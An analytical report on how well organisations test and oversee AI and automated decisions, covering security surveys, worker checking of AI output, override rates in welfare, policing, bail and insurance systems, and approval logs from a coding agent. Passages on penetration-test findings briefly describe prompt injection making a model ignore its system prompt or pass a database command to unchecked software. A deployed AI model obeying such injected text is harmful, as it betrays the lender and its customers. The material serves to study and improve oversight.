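HackerOne and Pentera both gain if readers decide they need more testing. This doesn't mean that either company invented its answers, as a sponsor has more influence over the questions, the thresholds and the choice of headline result. HackerOne, for example, could have led with the finding that two-thirds of large organisations test most of their AI. A sponsor can also benefit from making testing look common. Pentera offers its results as a benchmark for security chiefs, and a reader who learns that 96% of peers test AI scenarios may feel behind and buy something.

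A sponsor's interest is easier to see in how it interprets its results. Pentera says that confidence in AI security "correlates strongly" with how often organisations test, because 80% of executives whose organisations run quarterly penetration tests felt somewhat or very confident, compared with 71% of those with annual tests. That nine-point difference could be due to chance, even if the 300 respondents were split evenly between the two groups. Executives may also feel confident when their systems are not secure.

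HackerOne similarly found that organisations that test at least 91% of their AI were 16% less likely to report an AI-related attack or vulnerability in the past year. Testing may well have helped them, but it also uncovers vulnerabilities, which would increase the number of reports. The difference may also arise because organisations with only a few AI systems can easily test all of them and give attackers fewer targets. HackerOne's results fit this explanation, since organisations with eight to ten systems reported 82% more types of attack than those with two.

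Counting attacks and vulnerabilities together also produces a very high total: 84% of HackerOne's respondents reported at least one. Cobalt, which sells penetration tests, found that 20% of its respondents had experienced a large language model (LLM) security incident, which presumably excludes weaknesses that a company's own testers found first (*One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*). Another 18% were unsure and 19% preferred not to answer, according to SecurityBrief Asia's *AI flaws & supply-chain risks top new pentesting report* (2026).

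Cobalt has published several figures for how many organisations test the security of their generative AI products. *Organizations Fix Less Than Half of All Exploitable Vulnerabilities*, a Cobalt press release published by Business Wire in April 2025, states that 95% of firms had done penetration testing on their generative AI applications in the past year. Cobalt's *State of LLM Security Report 2025* states that 66% of organisations regularly assess the security of such products, including through penetration tests. A heading in the same report says that only one-third test regularly, but the text below it gives one-third as the share that do not, so the heading seems to be a mistake.

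The 95% and the 66% may both be right. A lender that tested its chatbot once before launch would count towards the 95% but not the 66%. For an organisation whose AI changes every few months, the 66% is more useful.

Despite their faults, these surveys consistently suggest that most large organisations with a security executive say they test at least some of their AI for weaknesses, and that a substantial minority say the testing is irregular or omits much of their AI. The surveys do not establish a precise share for either group, and none covers the small businesses that make up most deployers. Large organisations also seem to ask suppliers for little evidence of security testing. SecurityBrief Asia reports that 86% of the organisations in Cobalt's 2026 survey deploy vendors' tools, including non-AI tools, without proof that anyone has tested their security.

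### What penetration tests find

Test results are better evidence than survey answers because a tester has to identify and record a particular weakness. Cobalt publishes statistics on the tests it has carried out for clients. In both its 2025 report and its 2026 results, it rated 32% of the findings from tests of language-model applications as high or critical risk. The 2026 share across tests of all kinds was 12%.

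These are shares of findings, not of applications, so they do not show that a third of chatbots have a serious weakness, or that a chatbot has more serious weaknesses than a website. Suppose tests of the lender's website and chatbot each find three serious weaknesses, out of 25 findings for the website and nine for the chatbot. The serious share is then 12% for the website and 33% for the chatbot. Testers have examined websites for decades and have long lists of minor faults to look for, which may lower the serious share for websites.

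Many of the findings have little to do with AI. SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands where the software expects ordinary text, was the most common in 2024, at 19.4% of all findings in tests of AI and language-model applications. Stored cross-site scripting, in which an attacker saves code on a web page that then runs in other visitors' browsers, made up 9.7%. Both are old weaknesses of web applications. Prompt injection accounted for 11.5%.

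An ordinary penetration test that left out the language model could therefore still find much of what is wrong with the lender's chatbot. This makes relying on existing tools and methods look more reasonable. But the test would miss the prompt injection, which can combine with the other weaknesses. For example, a hostile message might cause the chatbot to pass a database command to software that fails to check it.

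Cobalt (2025) reported that its clients had fixed only 21% of the serious findings from language-model tests, compared with 69% of the serious findings from all its tests. In the 2026 results, the share for AI had risen to 38%, still the lowest of any application type Cobalt tests. Cobalt's *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* (2026) says that two serious AI vulnerabilities stay open for every one fixed, but a 38% fix rate puts the ratio nearer 1.6.

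The rise from 21% to 38% is encouraging, but the figures are not from two separate years. The earlier report used tests from 2022 to 2025, and the later one uses five years of testing. If the later report includes the same older findings, part of the increase may come from clients eventually fixing weaknesses they already knew about.

The repairs that clients did make took an average of 19 days in the 2025 report, the shortest for any type of test. The average covers only the weaknesses that clients fixed, so those left open for a year would not raise it. Cobalt says this speed may be misleading and suggests that clients choose the simpler repairs.

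Cobalt's other explanation is that fixing some weaknesses depends on the company that supplies the model. If the lender's testers write a message that makes the model ignore its system prompt, the lender can't retrain the model, but it can report the problem to the supplier and wait. Meanwhile, it can limit the damage by removing the chatbot's access to customer accounts, though customers would lose a feature they found useful. Some clients may have decided to accept the risk instead.

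Cobalt's clients are not typical of organisations that deploy AI. They chose to pay for a penetration test of an AI application, while most UK businesses do no penetration testing of any system. Their applications may be safer than average because they take security seriously, or riskier if they order tests mainly for applications that handle sensitive data or have already caused concern. The 32% could therefore be too high or too low for AI applications in general, and there is no good way to tell which from Cobalt's data.

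The direction of the error is easier to guess for repairs. Cobalt's clients had paid for a written list of their weaknesses, and most of the serious ones in AI had still not been fixed. Businesses that never order a test have no such list and may not learn of a weakness until an attacker uses it or a researcher scanning the internet finds it, so they have probably fixed a smaller share.

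## How often workers and managers say AI output goes unchecked

Surveys of human review cover workers as well as managers. Workers can describe what they did with a chatbot's answer, while managers may know only what is supposed to happen to it.

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues report in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025) that 66% of employees who use AI at work had relied on its output without evaluating it. In McKinsey's *The state of AI* (March 2025), 27% of respondents at organisations using generative AI said that employees review everything it produces before use. Neither figure measures the share of AI output that goes unchecked, and the 66% gives almost no indication of it.

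### What the 66% counts

A team at the University of Melbourne ran the employee survey, partly with money from KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm that also advises clients on AI. Between November 2024 and January 2025, the team surveyed 48,340 adults online in 47 countries. Of these, 32,352 had jobs and answered the questions about AI at work. The report calls them all employees, although 16% were self-employed and 7% owned a business.

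Participants came from research panels that matched each country's adults by age, gender and region, with a few exceptions. Each country supplied about 1,000 people, so New Zealand counts for about as much as India, and the 66% is closer to an average of 47 countries than to a share of the world's workers. In the emerging economies, the panels also had a higher share of graduates than the population, and graduates are more likely to use AI at work.

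The question asked workers "At your work, how often have you…" and listed several behaviours, including relying on AI output without evaluating the information. For this behaviour, 34% chose "never", 24% "rarely" and 42% "sometimes", "often" or "very often". The 66% is everyone who did not choose "never".

The question also set no time limit, so the 66% would include a worker who pasted one unchecked paragraph into a report two years ago and has checked everything since, as well as one who has never checked anything.

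The report's text indicates that this figure covers only workers who use AI. Since 27% of the workers surveyed never intentionally use it in their jobs, about 48% of all workers surveyed had relied on AI output without evaluating it at least once.

Elsewhere in their report, Gillespie and colleagues leave out employees who answered "rarely", as when they write that two in five sometimes or often can't complete their work without AI. Doing the same here would put the figure for unevaluated output at 42%, which is a better guide to how many workers use AI output without evaluating it more than once in a while.

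Melbourne Business School's press release *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025) states that "Many rely on AI output without evaluating accuracy (66%)", which sounds more alarming than the survey result. Readers could easily take the present tense to mean that two-thirds of workers habitually don't check. The release also refers to accuracy, while the survey item was about evaluating "the information". A worker who reads a chatbot's summary and decides that it is relevant has evaluated it in some sense, even if she never checks whether it is true.

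### How 66% of workers can mean 5% of outputs

Suppose that 100 workers each receive 21 answers from a chatbot, and each worker has a 5% chance of not checking any given answer. The chance that a worker checks all 21 is 0.95²¹, or 34%. About 34 of the workers can then truthfully say they have never relied on an unchecked answer, and the other 66 have relied on at least one, although only about 105 of the 2,100 answers, or 5%, went unchecked.

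Suppose instead that 34 of the workers check everything and 66 check nothing. Then 66% of the answers go unchecked. If the workers who check nothing get 50 chatbot answers each and the others get five, the share rises to 95%. A survey that asks only whether people have ever skipped a check would give the same result for all these workplaces.

The share of people who have ever skipped a check also depends on how much they use AI. If workers had the same 5% chance of skipping the check on each answer, 51% would have skipped at least one after 14 answers, 66% after 21 and 95% after about 60, even though none of them had become less careful.

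The survey results are consistent with this. Frequency of use strongly predicted what Gillespie and colleagues call complacent or inappropriate use, which includes relying on unevaluated output but also breaching company policy. Students who use AI tend to use it more often than workers do, and 76% of them had relied on its output without evaluating it, though students may also be less careful.

Differences between countries are hard to interpret for the same reason. The University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a figure of 57% in its Australian summary and 51% in its New Zealand summary. Less frequent use, rather than more careful checking, could account for some or all of the gap between New Zealand and the rest of the world. New Zealand is near the bottom of the 47 countries for using AI at work, and workers in advanced economies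 who use AI do so less often than those in emerging ones. About 37% of them use it at least weekly, compared with 49% in emerging economies.

The six-point difference between Australia and New Zealand may be due to chance. If about 400 AI users answered in each country, roughly what a sample of 1,000 adults would yield, the margin of error on the difference is about seven points.

The fieldwork ended in January 2025, and many people have used AI a great deal since then. If the same workers answered the same question now, we should expect a figure above 66%, even if they had all become somewhat more careful.

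### How often workers say they check

Workers in the same survey also reported how often they practised five habits, including verifying the accuracy of AI output before using it and considering a tool's limitations when making a decision. On average across the habits, about half answered "most of the time" or "always", and nearly all the others answered "rarely" or "sometimes". No more than 7% answered "never" for any one habit.

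Most workers who have relied on unchecked output therefore also check some of it. To estimate very roughly how much output goes unchecked, we can assume that the half who check "most of the time" or "always" check between 75% and 100% of the output, that the 45% who check "rarely" or "sometimes" check between 10% and 50%, and that the remaining 5% check nothing. Under these assumptions, the average worker leaves between 27% and 58% of AI output unchecked.

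This estimate is much worse than the 5% in the example, and probably more accurate. But it depends on what people mean by "sometimes". It also uses an average that includes habits such as thinking about the ethics of AI-generated content, which a worker may skip while still checking the facts.

This figure is also an average over workers, not outputs. About 23% of those who use AI at work use it daily. If each use produces one output, and daily users use AI 250 times a year, weekly users 50, monthly users 12 and everyone else four, daily users produce about 80% of the outputs. The share of output that goes unchecked therefore depends mainly on how often daily users check, which the published results don't include.

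These heavy users could plausibly be more careful than others or less careful. Gillespie and colleagues modelled which characteristics of workers at organisations that use AI are associated with "critical engagement", their term for the five habits combined.

| Characteristic | Standardised coefficient |
|---|---|
| AI literacy (self-rated knowledge and skill) | 0.41 |
| Trust in AI at work | −0.24 |
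| Experience of performance benefits from AI | 0.21 |
| Responsible AI governance at the organisation | 0.11 |
| Experience of negative effects from AI at work | 0.06 |

The coefficient for trust means that if two workers are alike on the other four characteristics but one trusts AI more by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary), her predicted critical engagement is 0.24 standard deviations lower. This makes sense, since people have little reason to check output they believe is reliable. Workers who use AI more often tend to trust it more, which suggests less checking, but they also rate their AI literacy higher, which suggests more.

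The strong result for literacy may partly reflect how the team measured it. The literacy measure included a statement about being able to identify ethical issues in the use of AI, and critical engagement included thinking about the ethical implications of AI-generated content. Somebody who agrees with the first will probably claim the second as well. Gillespie and colleagues also warn that their data are self-reports from a single point in time and can't establish what causes what.

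The pattern is similar for AI training. Workers with training were more likely than others to engage critically most of the time or always (53% compared with 40%), but also more likely to report complacent or inappropriate use (63% compared with 46%). These results are compatible because the 63% again includes anyone who answered "rarely", and people with training use AI more.

Gillespie and colleagues adjusted for frequency of use, and a fairly small difference remained. The adjustment can only be partial, because the top answer for frequency, "multiple times a day", covers both a worker who asks three questions and one who asks a hundred. They suggest other explanations, such as trained workers having formed bad habits before their employers wrote any guidelines. Training may also make people more aware of what they have failed to check, and so more likely to report it.

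Workers who felt more strain at work also reported more complacent use of AI. The correlation was moderate, at 0.31, so strain accounts for about a tenth of the variation in complacent use between workers. People may stop checking when they are short of time, but AI mistakes could also cause the strain.

Checking requires knowledge as well as time. The two in five workers who at least sometimes can't complete their work without AI are in a poor position to judge its output. For example, a loan officer who can't read a company's accounts may ask a chatbot to summarise them, but she can do little to check whether the summary is accurate.

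The consequences of failing to check are harder to measure. Over half of AI users (56%) said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI, including 25% who had done so rarely and 31% who had done so sometimes or more often. The survey did not link these mistakes to unchecked output, and some may have happened after a check that missed the error. Workers also can't report mistakes that nobody has noticed, and mistakes in unchecked output are the most likely to go unnoticed.

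All of these answers are self-reported. The survey was anonymous, but Gillespie and colleagues acknowledge that workers may still have under-reported careless use.

### What managers say about review

McKinsey asked about the organisation's output as a whole, which should give a better idea of how much goes unchecked. 27% of respondents said that employees review all content from generative AI. A similar share said that employees check 20% or less of it, according to IDM's *McKinsey Finds Workforce Fears Overblown as AI Implementation Grows*. Respondents in business, legal and other professional services were much more likely than those in other industries to say that employees review all of it.

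If 27% of organisations review all their generative AI content, another 27% review at most a fifth of it, and the remaining 46% fall in between, then the average organisation reviews between 36% and 78% and leaves between 22% and 64% unreviewed. This range overlaps with the estimate from workers' answers, but both ranges are so wide that the overlap is weak support for either.

In McKinsey's survey, 27% of respondents said their organisations review all AI output, which is hard to reconcile with what workers say. Only 34% of AI users in the Melbourne survey said they had never relied on AI output without evaluating it. If these users were spread at random among employers, only about 4% of organisations with three AI users (0.34³) would have nobody who had ever skipped a check, and almost no organisations with ten AI users would.

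The two surveys covered different people, and careful workers may be concentrated in careful firms, so this calculation is rough. More importantly, McKinsey's respondents may well have thought only of content that leaves the organisation, because the survey's examples were a chatbot's response before a customer sees it and an AI-generated image before it goes into marketing materials. They may not have considered an employee who asks a chatbot to explain a spreadsheet formula. An employee may also rely on a draft without evaluating it because a colleague will review it later. Still, the most likely explanation for much of the 27% is that these respondents were describing a rule, since someone who has told staff to check everything can sincerely answer that staff do so.

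The lender's chatbot is supposed to reply within seconds, so no employee can read its answers before customers do. If the chatbot sends 5,000 replies and the marketing team uses 40 AI-generated images each day, and someone approves every image, the lender reviews less than 1% of its AI content before use. A marketing director who thinks first of the images could still answer that the lender reviews "all" of it.

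*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports McKinsey's survey from two editions later, which 1,719 people answered in May and June 2026. As part of a list of good practices, McKinsey asked whether an organisation has determined how and when the outputs of its models need a "human in the loop", for instance to validate their accuracy. The question measures whether the organisation has made that decision, not how much review takes place. The lender could answer yes if it had decided that officers must approve every refusal, or if it had decided that the chatbot needs no review. The answers therefore can't show whether the 27% has risen or fallen.

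Tinkoff and colleagues associate deciding where people need to check AI output with "AI high performers", the 6% of respondents who attribute at least 5% of their organisation's operating profit to AI and describe its value as significant. The practice may help organisations make money from AI, but there were only 92 high performers, and they assessed their own success. They also spent more on AI and redesigned more of their work around it, so the effect of human review would be hard to isolate.

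McKinsey gives the roles of 1,490 respondents who use AI in their own jobs, and 72% of them were top executives or other senior managers. People in these roles are well placed to know whether a review policy exists, but less so to know whether staff read the output day to day.

Reviewing output before use is becoming a less complete form of oversight as organisations adopt AI agents, which can plan and carry out several steps of a task on their own. In the 2026 survey, 40% of respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue said they were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. An agent that looks up a customer, changes an address and sends a confirmation produces a result at every step. If an employee reads only the confirmation, it is unclear whether she has reviewed the output.

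AI coding tools also give organisations more software to check themselves. Almost a third of respondents (32%) said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with these tools. Had the organisation bought the software, the supplier would normally have been responsible for at least some of the testing.

Workers in advanced economies are less confident than those in emerging economies that their employers oversee AI. In the Melbourne survey, among workers in advanced economies whose organisations use AI, 52% agreed that their organisation regularly monitors its AI systems, and 55% agreed that there are people accountable for overseeing its use of AI. In emerging economies, the figures were 71% and 72%. These include workers who only "somewhat" agreed, and many of them can't have known for certain, since a warehouse worker,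 for example, has little reason to hear about an analyst at head office who tracks a model's error rate.

### Unread drafts and decisions about people

Most of this evidence is about people who use AI to help with their own work. In the Melbourne survey, 73% of workers who use AI used general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, and 45% used voice assistants such as Siri. Only 18% used specialised tools for tasks such as predictive analytics or workflow automation, and 18%, possibly including some of the same people, used systems their organisation had developed or customised. The lender's credit model would be one of these two less common types.

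The 66% covers people who relied on AI output without evaluating it, whether the stakes were low or high. A loan officer would be included if she asked a chatbot to shorten a letter and sent it without rereading it, or if she accepted a credit model's recommendation to refuse a loan without opening the file. The unread letter may be clumsy, but accepting the recommendation may deny a loan to somebody who would have repaid it.

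Some output hardly needs checking, such as a voice assistant's conversion of miles into kilometres. We therefore couldn't judge how much harm results from unchecked output even if we knew precisely how common it was, unless the figure separated trivial answers from important ones.

People may treat a decision about a person differently from a draft. A loan officer may take more care over a refusal because she knows what it means for the applicant. She may take less if she gets 200 cases a day, the software has already filled in a recommendation, and she has to write an explanation to overrule it. When she uses a chatbot, she has usually chosen to ask the question and will put her own name to the result, but with the credit model she can tell herself that the decision was the lender's.

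The Melbourne survey asked about managerial decisions such as hiring, promotions, pay rises and the allocation of work, but only about how much AI involvement workers would find acceptable. The largest group, 45%, wanted humans to have 75% of the decision-making and AI 25%. Another 29% preferred an even split, 14% wanted no AI involvement, and 12% wanted AI to have most or all of the control.

Although 88% want people to have at least half of the control, it isn't clear what a reviewer would have to do. A manager could decide three-quarters of the cases herself and leave the rest to the software, or she could look at every case and give the software's score a quarter of the weight. She could also approve whatever it recommends while believing that she is making most of the decision, which would be visible only in a log of how often she overrules it.

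## How often people overrule automated decisions in practice

Case records show that staff overrule some automated systems far more often than others. Clerks in Polish job centres changed just under 1% of a computer's decisions about unemployed people. In Kentucky, the median judge overruled a risk tool's default in about two-thirds of the cases where it favoured release.

Neither rate shows how many of the system's mistakes people caught. Records such as the time a reviewer spent on each case are sometimes more informative.

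Most of the public systems with such records are much simpler than a language model. They add up points from a questionnaire or compare a claim with a list. But the official who uses them, like the loan officer with the credit model, can change the score or decision the software produces.

### Job centres, police stations and prisons

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a computer-based interview to sort unemployed people into three profiles. According to GISWatch, a publication on technology and human rights, the software gave each piece of data 0 to 8 points, and the total determined a person's profile and the kinds of help they could apply for. In an article from HIIG, a Berlin research institute, the shares of unemployed people in the three profiles are given as 2%, 65% and 33%. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*,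 found that the tool shut many people out of employment programmes and that they had no right of appeal.

Clerks in Polish labour offices could accept or refuse the profile that an automated system gave each unemployed person. Early statistics cited in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland: Government to scrap controversial unemployment scoring system* show that clerks overrode the system in just under one case in 100. Most clerks lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and they feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned a change. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, gathered statistics from 100 labour offices, interviewed officials and unemployed people, and recommended a right of appeal. The government then decided to scrap the system.

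This very low rate may not capture every time clerks changed the outcome. Clerks conducted the interviews themselves, and a question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 ready-made answers. A clerk who wanted a different profile for someone could presumably choose a different answer, and the case would still be counted as one where she accepted the computer's decision.

Police in Spain use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner will suffer it again, and the protection she gets depends on the result. Officers may change the automatic risk score, but Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* states that they keep it in 95% of cases. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, began an external audit in 2021 to try to reconstruct how the system works, after the Interior Ministry took no action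 on its offer of a free internal audit.

The evidence for the 95% figure was weak at first. The Markup's *Police Are Looking to Algorithms to Predict Domestic Violence* (2022) notes that Eticas had only limited data. Spanish officials later gave the same figure to the New York Times, whose investigation also appeared as The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). This makes the figure more credible, unless the officials were repeating the published number. Police were still using VioGén at the time.

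Prisons in Catalonia use RisCanvi to estimate the risk that an inmate will reoffend after release, but professionals make the final decision on parole. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports that their evaluation seems to match the algorithm's in the great majority of cases. A match does not show that the professional deferred to the software, because a psychologist could read the whole file and reach the same conclusion.

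RisCanvi remained in use after two audits published in 2024. One, Dribia's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), analysed data from the Catalan justice ministry for 2015 to 2020. According to Euronews (2024), Dribia found no serious bias by age, gender or nationality, but the algorithm failed to detect that inmates under 30 who had been violent in prison were likely to reoffend. The justice department told the newspaper Ara that the audit it had commissioned found a "robust predictive capacity". If both are right, professionals could reasonably agree with RisCanvi most of the time but should overrule it more often for those younger inmates. Their overall rate of agreement with RisCanvi would not show whether they do so.

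*El Estado algorítmico*, a legal study of VioGén and RisCanvi, concludes that the human oversight that the EU's AI Act requires is ineffective in practice. That may be true, but the high rates at which people agree with the two systems aren't enough to show it.

### Judges who kept overruling the score

Kentucky made risk assessments mandatory in bail decisions in 2011. The assessment predicts whether a defendant will commit a new crime or fail to appear in court. For defendants rated low or moderate risk, the default was release without money bail, but a judge could override it.

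Judges usually overruled automated recommendations to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The median judge granted such release to only 37% of these defendants, according to the American Constitution Society (2018), a US legal organisation. If judges had followed every recommendation, the share of these defendants released before trial would have risen from 63% to 100%, but it rose only to 67%.

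Another figure for the same reform makes the tool look more influential. The share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 points in the months after the assessments became mandatory, according to a 2018 study by the law professor Megan Stevenson, reported by The Intercept (2020). Total release could still have risen by only four points if many of these people would otherwise have paid bail and gone home. By the same logic, a judge who overruled the default often made the defendant pay for release rather than stay longer in jail.

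The effect also faded, and more than half of the initial increase had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told The Intercept. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, she wrote that there was "virtually no evidence" on how such tools affect jail numbers, crime or racial disparities, because earlier research had mostly discussed what ought to happen. Garrett and Monahan, in *Judging Risk*, also present evidence that judges often have wide discretion over risk scores and sometimes fail to use them.

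A judge can override a risk score she believes, so Kentucky's high override rate does not show that judges caught many errors. She may demand bail because she thinks a 10% chance of a new crime is too high. In that case she disagrees with the state's policy on how much risk to tolerate, and the prediction may still be accurate. She may also worry more about news coverage of a man she released than about jailing someone needlessly, which would go unreported.

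### Why the override rate alone cannot show deference

The override rate depends on the system's error rate (*e*), the catch rate (*c*) and the false override rate (*f*):

override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

The first term is the share of all decisions that reviewers changed from wrong to right, and the second is the share they changed from right to wrong. The table applies the formula to two invented lenders, each with 1,000 automated decisions.

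| | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate of the credit model (*e*) | 5% | 20% |
| Wrong decisions by the model | 50 | 200 |
| Catch rate (*c*) | 60% | 15% |
| Wrong decisions that officers correct | 30 | 30 |
| False override rate (*f*) | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Right decisions that officers spoil | about 2 | about 2 |
| Override rate | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Wrong decisions left after review | about 22 | about 172 |

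Officers at both lenders change about 32 decisions. At lender A they catch most of the model's errors, and at lender B they miss 170 out of 200. A manager who saw only the 3.2% override rate could not tell the two lenders apart, because that rate depends on three quantities the manager doesn't know.

However, because *f* cannot be negative, *e* × *c* can't exceed the override rate, so the catch rate is at most the override rate divided by the error rate. If the Polish software put one person in ten in the wrong profile, clerks who overrode 1% of profiles corrected at most a tenth of its errors. If it misplaced only one person in 200, they could have corrected every error. Spanish police, whose override rate was 5%, could have caught more than half of VioGén's errors only if its error rate was below 10%. A low override rate is therefore strong evidence of poor review only if we know that the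 system is often wrong.

The error rate of a system that predicts risk is hard to establish. According to The Star, about 8% of the women whom VioGén classed as at negligible risk later reported further harm, as did 14% of those at low risk. These figures are not error rates, because the system could correctly estimate that 14 in 100 women will suffer further violence without identifying which 14.

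Since 2007, current or former partners have killed at least 247 women whom VioGén had assessed. In a judicial review of 98 of these killings, 55 of the women had negligible or low scores. Each of these cases deserves an investigation into what the officer knew and could have changed. But judging the scores also requires knowing how many of all assessed women score that low. If 80% did, killings would be much rarer among them than among the rest, but if 40% did, killings would be more common among them and the scores would be misleading. Protection also complicates the comparison, because a high score may lead the police to guard a woman and so prevent an attack.

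Officers can raise a woman's risk level by hand, according to The Markup. If nearly all overrides are increases, few of the 5% that officers overrode lowered a score that was too high, and the most important figure is the share of too-low scores that officers raised.

### What timing reveals about insurance denials

The strongest evidence about human review at Cigna, a large US health insurer, is how long it took. Cigna's PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) process checks whether the test or treatment on a claim is on a list of those Cigna accepts for the patient's diagnosis. If it isn't on the list, a doctor employed by Cigna signs the denial.

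In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported from internal documents that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims in this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," a former Cigna doctor said.

There is no override rate for PxDx, because the spreadsheets listed denials and it is unclear how many claims the system approved or how often a doctor refused to sign. But doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, which is too little time to open a patient's file, read it and form a medical opinion. The average could include some careful reviews, but not many. If the doctors had spent a full minute on one claim in every 100, they would have had about 0.6 seconds for each of the others.

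Alan Muney, an executive who helped develop the process, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. He called manual review of each denial an "administrative hassle" that would require many more doctors. Many states nevertheless require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer denies it on medical grounds.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said the process was designed to speed up payment for routine screenings and applies only after patients have been treated. In its answer to a class action, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". The distinction may matter in court, but a doctor who signs a prepared denial in about a second has deferred to it whether it came from an algorithm or a simple list.

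In 2025 a federal judge in California allowed claims against Cigna for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition to proceed, partly because Cigna's terms require a doctor to evaluate whether care is necessary (Courthouse News, *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*, 2025). By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and a second class action was under way in Connecticut (*Joint Stipulation*, 2026). On 30 October the California plaintiffs asked the court to approve a class of 3 million people (Hoff, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, 2026). If the case goes to trial, the evidence may show how often a doctor declined to sign.

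### What appeals can and cannot measure

Insurers' records of what happens after a decision are mostly records of appeals, and so few people appeal that the results leave much uncertain about the error rate.

In a letter to Cigna, a congressional committee noted that members of the company's Medicare Advantage plans, private plans for older and disabled Americans, appealed about one in five denials of advance approval for care. About 80% of the appeals succeeded, according to ProPublica. These figures do not cover PxDx denials, which Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal.

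People appealed 20% of the Medicare Advantage denials, and 80% of those appeals succeeded. If every appeal reached the right result, at least 16% of all the denials were wrong. The share could be as high as 96%, but only if every denial that nobody appealed was also wrong, which is unlikely. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true share is likely to be well below 80%, but the appeals don't show how far below.

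The range is even wider in a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, another insurer, over nH Predict, software that estimates how many days of rehabilitation a patient should need. The plaintiffs allege that patients won about 90% of appeals but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. The widely quoted "90% error rate" comes from the lawsuit and applies only to appealed denials. On these figures, patients overturned about 0.18% of all denials, and the appeals provide almost no evidence about the 99.8% that were not appealed.

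The same newsletter, which campaigns against insurers' practices, describes internal documents that may be more relevant to human review. The subsidiary that built nH Predict set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the days the software projected, and staff who missed it risked discipline. An employee might read every file, conclude that a patient needs another week and still follow the software. Her employer would record a very low override rate, although she was not deferring to the software in the strict sense, because she had examined the case. The Polish clerks who feared their supervisors were in a similar position. More training in how to spot errors would help them little if correcting an error put their jobs at risk.

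### Two natural experiments

The best data on how much people defer to automated recommendations comes from accidents in which a system shows some reviewers the wrong output. Researchers can then compare how people respond to right and wrong recommendations in real work, without planting errors themselves.

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers who answer a child-abuse hotline see a risk score and decide whether a report needs investigation. For a time, the software displayed wrong scores because it miscalculated some inputs about families' previous contact with child-welfare services. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) worked out the correct scores and found that workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

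This is much better evidence than an override rate, because workers who accepted whatever appeared on the screen would have followed wrong scores as often as right ones. It also shows that people can notice a system's errors during ordinary work, which readers might doubt after the Polish and Cigna cases.

The reason seems to be that the workers had another source of information. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020), they could look up the correct history in the county's own data systems and had enough autonomy to act on it. Even a careful loan officer can't notice that a model has used the wrong income if she sees only the credit score and not the applicant's payslip.

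In this study, a "wrong" score is one that differs from what the software should have displayed, though it may have fit the family better than the intended score. The Allegheny workers caught calculation errors, but the comparison doesn't show whether they would have noticed when a correctly calculated score was misleading about a particular child.

Kentucky provided a natural experiment between 2011 and 2013, when the recommendations given to judges changed but the predictions about defendants stayed the same. The economist Alex Albright used this change to isolate the effect of the recommendations and found that they influenced bail decisions independently of the predictions. So although judges overruled the default recommendation in about two-thirds of cases, it still influenced them in others. The override rate doesn't capture this influence because it measures how often judges departed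 from the recommendation, not how often the recommendation changed their decision.

The lender could run a similar test using its own records, by changing the label on a group of scores from "refuse" to "refer to an officer", keeping the credit model the same, and checking whether officers approved more applicants with those scores. A large increase would suggest that in many cases officers had been following the label rather than judging the applicant's file.

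### Approvals and interruptions of AI agents

Logs from AI agents now cover far more human decisions than any of these public systems. The most detailed come from Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Until recently, it normally asked the user to approve each action, such as running a command or changing a file.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude's routine requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Anthropic takes this contrast as a sign that many people approve the routine requests by reflex.

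The 97% figure could come from either careful or careless users, because most commands are harmless and even a user who read every one would approve nearly all of them. Users who reject a plan may also just prefer a different design, rather than have caught an error. Anthropic has better evidence from an experiment in which most paid testers approved a dangerous command planted among the requests.

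The 97% approval rate also excludes actions that ran without a prompt, which nobody reviewed beforehand. A quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts switched off, and 62% of users have at some point switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. If half of an agent's actions triggered a prompt and the user rejected 3% of those, rejections would have stopped only 1.5% of the agent's actions.

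People supervise Claude Code differently as they use it more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work from when Claude starts until it stops), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic suggests that people move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

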